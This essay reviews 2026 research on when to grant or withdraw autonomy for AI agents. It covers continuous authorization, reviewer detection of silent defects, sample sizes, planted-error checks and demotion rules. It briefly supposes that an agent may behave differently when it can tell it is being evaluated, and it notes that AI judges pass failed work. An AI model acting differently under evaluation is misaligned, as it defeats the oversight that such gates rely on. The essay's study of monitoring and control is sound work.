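Passing a gate in March may not predict how well an agent will work in June. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes recalculating an agent's authority whenever something relevant changes. Evidence counts only while it is both valid and applicable. Suppose a company tested a trading agent in calm markets. If markets turn volatile, the test results are still valid but no longer applicable, so the software withdraws any authority that depended on them. It can also restore or extend authority, up to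 a ceiling that the person responsible has set.

Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated broker.

| What changed | What happened to the agent's authority |
|---|---|
| A different model replaced the tested one | It shrank (Shajari doesn't report by how much) |
| The market left the tested conditions | The order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and the agent could only propose simulated trades |
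| The market returned to normal | The software restored the authority |
| The dashboard's colour theme changed | Nothing |
| The agent used an approval issued before a reduction | The software rejected the order before it reached the broker |

These tests showed that the code follows its rules, but they didn't test whether the rules are good. The software reacted to the market because someone had listed market conditions among the assumptions behind the evidence, and it would have ignored a change that nobody had listed. In another test, given identical evidence about the same change, a cautious policy set a limit of $1,000 with no live trading, while a more tolerant one set a limit of $5,000 with live trading. Someone therefore still has to decide how much risk to accept, even when the evidence is perfect.

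Shajari tested the loss and recovery of authority but not promotion from a lower starting level, which a company would need in order to review less work.

### Promotion on a low correction rate

How often reviewers correct an agent is the easiest evidence to collect when deciding whether to give it more autonomy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a rule that promotes an agent for a type of action once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged. The threshold comes from a practitioner's article and is not backed by measurements. Claude Code users already approve nearly all permission prompts, so a rule like this could promote an agent because people approved its proposals out of habit.

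Weber and Taneja (2026) set a more careful standard in *The Digital Apprentice*. They keep a separate record for each skill and divide it into blocks of outputs. The agent gains autonomy if reviewers corrected a smaller share of the latest block than of the block three earlier, the latest share is below a fixed limit, and a person signs off. Where an automatic quality score is available, enough outputs must also pass on that score.

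Under the first condition, an agent whose work needed no corrections from the start would never qualify, because its correction rate could not fall. An unchanged agent would meet both conditions on the correction rate if its reviewers gradually stopped checking its work. Weber and Taneja recognise this second problem and recommend monitoring the reviewers. Their pilot measured the quality of the agent's answers but did not test the promotion rule.

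### What 36 programmers missed

A low correction rate is stronger evidence of an agent's reliability when reviewers catch more of its defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how many defects reviewers catch in a study of 36 programmers, who each completed six short Python tasks using a coding agent. The tasks came in two rounds of three, and in each round the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed. All work had to pass automatic checks before hand-off, and the instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functions.

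In one task, the agent had to add up each gym member's charges and subtract refunds. The defective version ignored refunds but passed the automatic checks. A programmer could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Most of the misses came after some review. In 65 of the 71 cases the programmer went beyond the compulsory checks, often by rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined something specific to the task's requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that would have exposed the defect. In five of those 35 cases, they looked at the evidence but did not recognise what it meant.

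Programmers' confidence did little to distinguish hits from misses. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore add almost no useful information to a gate.

Programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, at least when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen programmers resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. Programmers also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so a company couldn't expect to double detection by making reviewers spend longer on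 each task.

Detection rose from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second. Participants chose better checks and understood the results more often, though they were no more likely to do extra checking. Between the rounds they had seen how their first three programs performed, which may have taught them what to look for. They had also learned that the study contained traps, and one participant described checking more thoroughly for that reason. Reviewers at work seldom learn so quickly what they missed, so the second-round figure probably overstates how well they would do. Confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

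Programming skill seems to matter too. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own skill. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The most striking result is also among the least certain. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This would make sense if a visible failure made people more alert only until the next correct task. But the second group had only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with detection rates from 8% to 75%. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for the task. Elsewhere they report that participants resolved 40% of the silent defects that followed a visible failure, which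 would be 14 of 35, but the two groups total only 13. If the missing resolved defect belongs to the group of 11, the difference could easily be chance.

The study may overstate how well people review an agent's work. Four of every six programs were defective, so reviewers had far more reason for suspicion than they would with an agent that is nearly always right.

### How a weak reviewer improves the record

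Suppose 5% of an agent's outputs contain silent defects and reviewers catch 39% of them. Of 1,000 outputs, 50 are defective, and reviewers catch about 20 of these and pass about 30. The recorded defect rate is then about 2%, less than half the true rate.

Changes in the record can also mislead. If detection rises from 28% to 51%, as it did between the two rounds, the recorded rate rises from 1.4% to 2.6%. An agent that hasn't changed then looks nearly twice as bad, and a strict rule might demote it because its reviewers improved. If reviewers grow careless and detection falls to 9%, the recorded rate drops below 0.5% and the agent looks ready for promotion.

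Missed defects also lengthen the record a company needs. Say it wants to be 95% confident that the agent's silent-defect rate is below 1%. If the rate were exactly 1% and review were perfect, the chance of *n* clean outputs in a row would be 0.99^*n*. That chance falls to 5% at

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298

so about 300 clean outputs are enough. If reviewers catch only a share *d* of the defects, an output gets a recorded defect with probability 0.01*d*, and the formula becomes

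*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.01*d*)

| Reviewers | Share of silent defects caught | Clean outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 300 |
| Advanced programmers | 57% | 520 |
| All participants | 39% | 760 |
| Beginners | 17% | 1,800 |
| All participants, on the hardest task | 8% | 3,600 |

A company that assumed perfect review and stopped at 300 would really have shown only that the defect rate is below about 2.5%.

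The calculation assumes that the defect rate stays constant, that outputs are independent (one misunderstanding doesn't spoil twenty at once), that all defects are equally easy to catch, and that reviewers never record a defect that isn't there. The company must also fix the length of the run in advance. If it waits for any clean stretch of 300 in a long record, a bad agent will eventually produce one by chance.

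The formula also treats the detection rate as known. With 28 successes in 71 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 29% to 51%, which puts the requirement between about 590 and 1,040 outputs. The 39% rate counts only defects that participants resolved. Including those they recognised but failed to fix would raise the count to 32 of 71 and lower the requirement to about 660 outputs.

All these figures assume that reviewers found no defects. If they found one, the company would need about 470 outputs under perfect review and 1,200 at 39% detection. A good agent can also easily fail. If its true defect rate is 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, it has only a 22% chance of producing 300 perfectly reviewed outputs without a defect.

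### New models, harder tasks and higher stakes

At ten outputs per working day, reviewing 760 takes about 15 weeks. By then the company may want a newer model. In Shajari's terms, the old record is still valid but may no longer apply. A newer model will often be better on average, but it can still make mistakes the old one didn't, and reviewers used to the old model may look for those mistakes in the wrong places.

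Rebuilding the record from zero after every update would be very wasteful, and few companies would do it. A reasonable compromise is to run the new version on the old version's tasks, particularly those with known defects, and reduce its autonomy until it has done at least as well. Khan and Kumar K S intend roughly this with their replayed tests.

A change in the mix of tasks can be just as serious, even when the model stays the same. For example, an agent might introduce silent defects in 0.5% of routine changes and 10% of complex ones. If 95% of its work is routine, its overall rate is just under 1%, and it could deserve to pass the gate. If its managers then give it equal numbers of routine and complex changes, the rate rises to more than 5%.

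Higher stakes make each defect more expensive without changing the defect rate. At a rate of 1%, defects that cost $100 each to fix add an average of $1 to the cost of every output, and defects that cost $1 million each add $10,000. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), the autonomy an organisation allows an agent depends partly on whether the agent's actions are reversible. Changes to a code repository usually are, unlike commands to an industrial chemical process.

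*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers about granting agents more autonomy. Reliability came up in 66% of responses, but 59% asked for something that would help when the agent is wrong, such as limits on what it can access, a log of its actions or a way to undo them.

A promoted agent also works under different conditions from those in which it built its record. A person who approves each step may correct a misunderstanding early, which improves the finished work. Without that person, the same misunderstanding can affect the whole job. An agent might also behave differently when it can tell that someone is evaluating it. Shajari acknowledges that genuine, up-to-date evidence could then overstate how well the agent behaves in live use, and that the proposed system doesn't account for this.

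### Catching more of the defects

Since so much depends on the detection rate, the most direct remedy is a second check by a different reviewer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI review agents on past code changes that had each introduced a bug that people later confirmed. On open-source projects, the best agent identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging the change and 64.2% of those they caught only afterwards.

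If a reviewer like this and a programmer missed defects independently, together they would catch about 83% of them, and the required run would fall from 760 outputs to 360. They probably miss some of the same defects, though, because a bug that is hard for one to spot will often be hard for the other. The review agents did worse on complex changes, and much worse on private company code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the project. The test also includes only bugs that somebody eventually found.

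Any reviewer needs to know what the program is supposed to do. In small experiments reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer found every planted bug that was visible from the code. Its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% for bugs that broke only a convention of the field, such as how to count days when splitting an insurance premium. Written requirements, or tests derived from them, would help more with such bugs than another reviewer reading the same code.

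If the agent writes the tests, a reviewer still has to judge whether the tests are correct. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short AI-written statements of what must be true of a function's result. The programmers judged 74% of the correct statements accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident in both cases. They were poor at telling the two apart (d′ of about 0.6). Plain-English explanations didn't help overall, and bad explanations made the programmers more confident.

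AI judges can also make an agent's record look better than it is. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that judges from one tier of models consistently passed work that had failed, and it advises against basing a release decision only on an unvalidated judge's score. It recommends adding a simple rule-based check of whether the agent changed the records it was asked to change.

Waiting reveals more defects because users run into them. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that AI agents found in whole code repositories with those that maintainers later fixed. The best of ten models found only 20.8% of the later-fixed bugs, though most of the bugs the agents reported were real. Later fixes therefore reveal many bugs that an automated audit would miss.

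The drawback is delay. If half of the defects that reviewers miss surface within three months, total detection rises to about 70% and the company needs only 430 clean outputs, but each must be at least three months old. A defect in a rarely used feature may stay hidden much longer. It can also be hard to tell which change caused a bug. Yang and colleagues traced bugs to earlier changes by finding who had last edited the faulty lines, then discarded 37% of the 1,168 matches after an AI model checked them more closely.

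### Planting errors to measure reviewers

None of these checks measures how good the company's own reviewers are. The company can measure this with what Weber and Taneja call "seeded checks", planting known defects among the agent's outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted defects, or 40%, and also record 20 real defects in 1,000 outputs. If they catch real defects at the same rate as planted ones, the outputs contain 20 / 0.4 = 50 real defects, a rate of 5%.

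Planting defects also lets the company notice when its reviewers have stopped paying attention, but only if it plants a fair number. With 50, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%, so the defect rate, estimated at 5%, could be anywhere from 3.7% to 7.2%. Chance variation in the real defects would widen that range further.

Making the planted defects resemble real ones is harder. Detection varied ninefold across the gym tasks, even though all of them contained planted defects. A company that planted mostly easy errors would overestimate its reviewers and give the agent more autonomy too soon. The company also has to remove any planted defects that reviewers miss before the code ships.

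Reviewers who expect planted errors may look harder, as participants seem to have done in the second round. This would help if the company kept planting errors permanently. If it stopped once the agent had passed its gate, reviewers would become less attentive than they were when the company measured them.

### Separate records for different tasks

Keeping a separate record for each skill prevents an agent from earning autonomy on easy work and using it on hard work. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a sales agent can assess potential customers with full autonomy but can only draft contract terms, even within the same call. Actions such as large refunds always need approval. The design does not specify how results should change a skill's level of autonomy.

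Keeping a separate record for each type of task makes each record grow more slowly. An agent with five types of task would need 760 clean outputs in each, or 3,800 in total, and the rare types might never reach 760. Broader categories accumulate outputs faster but mix tasks of different difficulty. Because rare tasks are often risky too, a permanent approval step suits them. It adds little time and avoids granting autonomy on a record as short as twelve contracts.

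### Demotion without delay

Nearly all these schemes make autonomy slow to gain and quick to lose. This makes sense when an agent with too much autonomy can do more harm than one with too little. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated such a rule. It combines the agent's trust, stability and risk, each on a scale from 0 to 1, into a readiness score:

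score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority. The agent moves up one level after three consecutive scores clearly above its current band. It moves down immediately if the score drops by more than 0.10 in a single step. The comparison rule required three consecutive scores to move an agent up or down.

In each of 100 simulated runs, the agent got worse during a 20-step period. The table shows how many of those steps it spent with more authority than its score warranted.

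| How the agent got worse | Fast demotion | Same rule both ways |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 10 steps | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 steps | 15.9 | 9.9 |

Fast demotion worked very well when an agent's score collapsed suddenly, but it failed when the decline was gradual. In the gradual case, a typical agent's score fell from about 0.52 to 0.21, which should have taken it from level 3 to level 1. The fall was spread over ten steps of about 0.03 each, so it never triggered a demotion. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on how low the score is, but they have not tested it. The agents were simulated and the simulation supplied their scores, so the study does not address the problem of measuring them.

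That problem gets worse after promotion, because the company reviews less. If 5% of an agent's outputs are defective and reviewers catch 39% of those defects, they record about one defect every 51 outputs when they review everything, and about one every 510 when they sample one output in ten. Even if the company can demote an agent instantly, the evidence for doing so arrives ten times more slowly. Planted errors don't speed this up, since they measure the reviewers, not the agent. Automatic tests on every output would speed it up, as would keeping the sampling rate high for the first few hundred outputs at a new level.

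Demoting an agent also returns its work to the people whose reviews let the defects through. If a visible failure triggered the demotion, these reviewers may be at their most alert, since participants resolved half of the silent defects that came right after such a failure. A company could use that alertness by having them recheck the agent's recent work immediately, before a few correct outputs reassure them.
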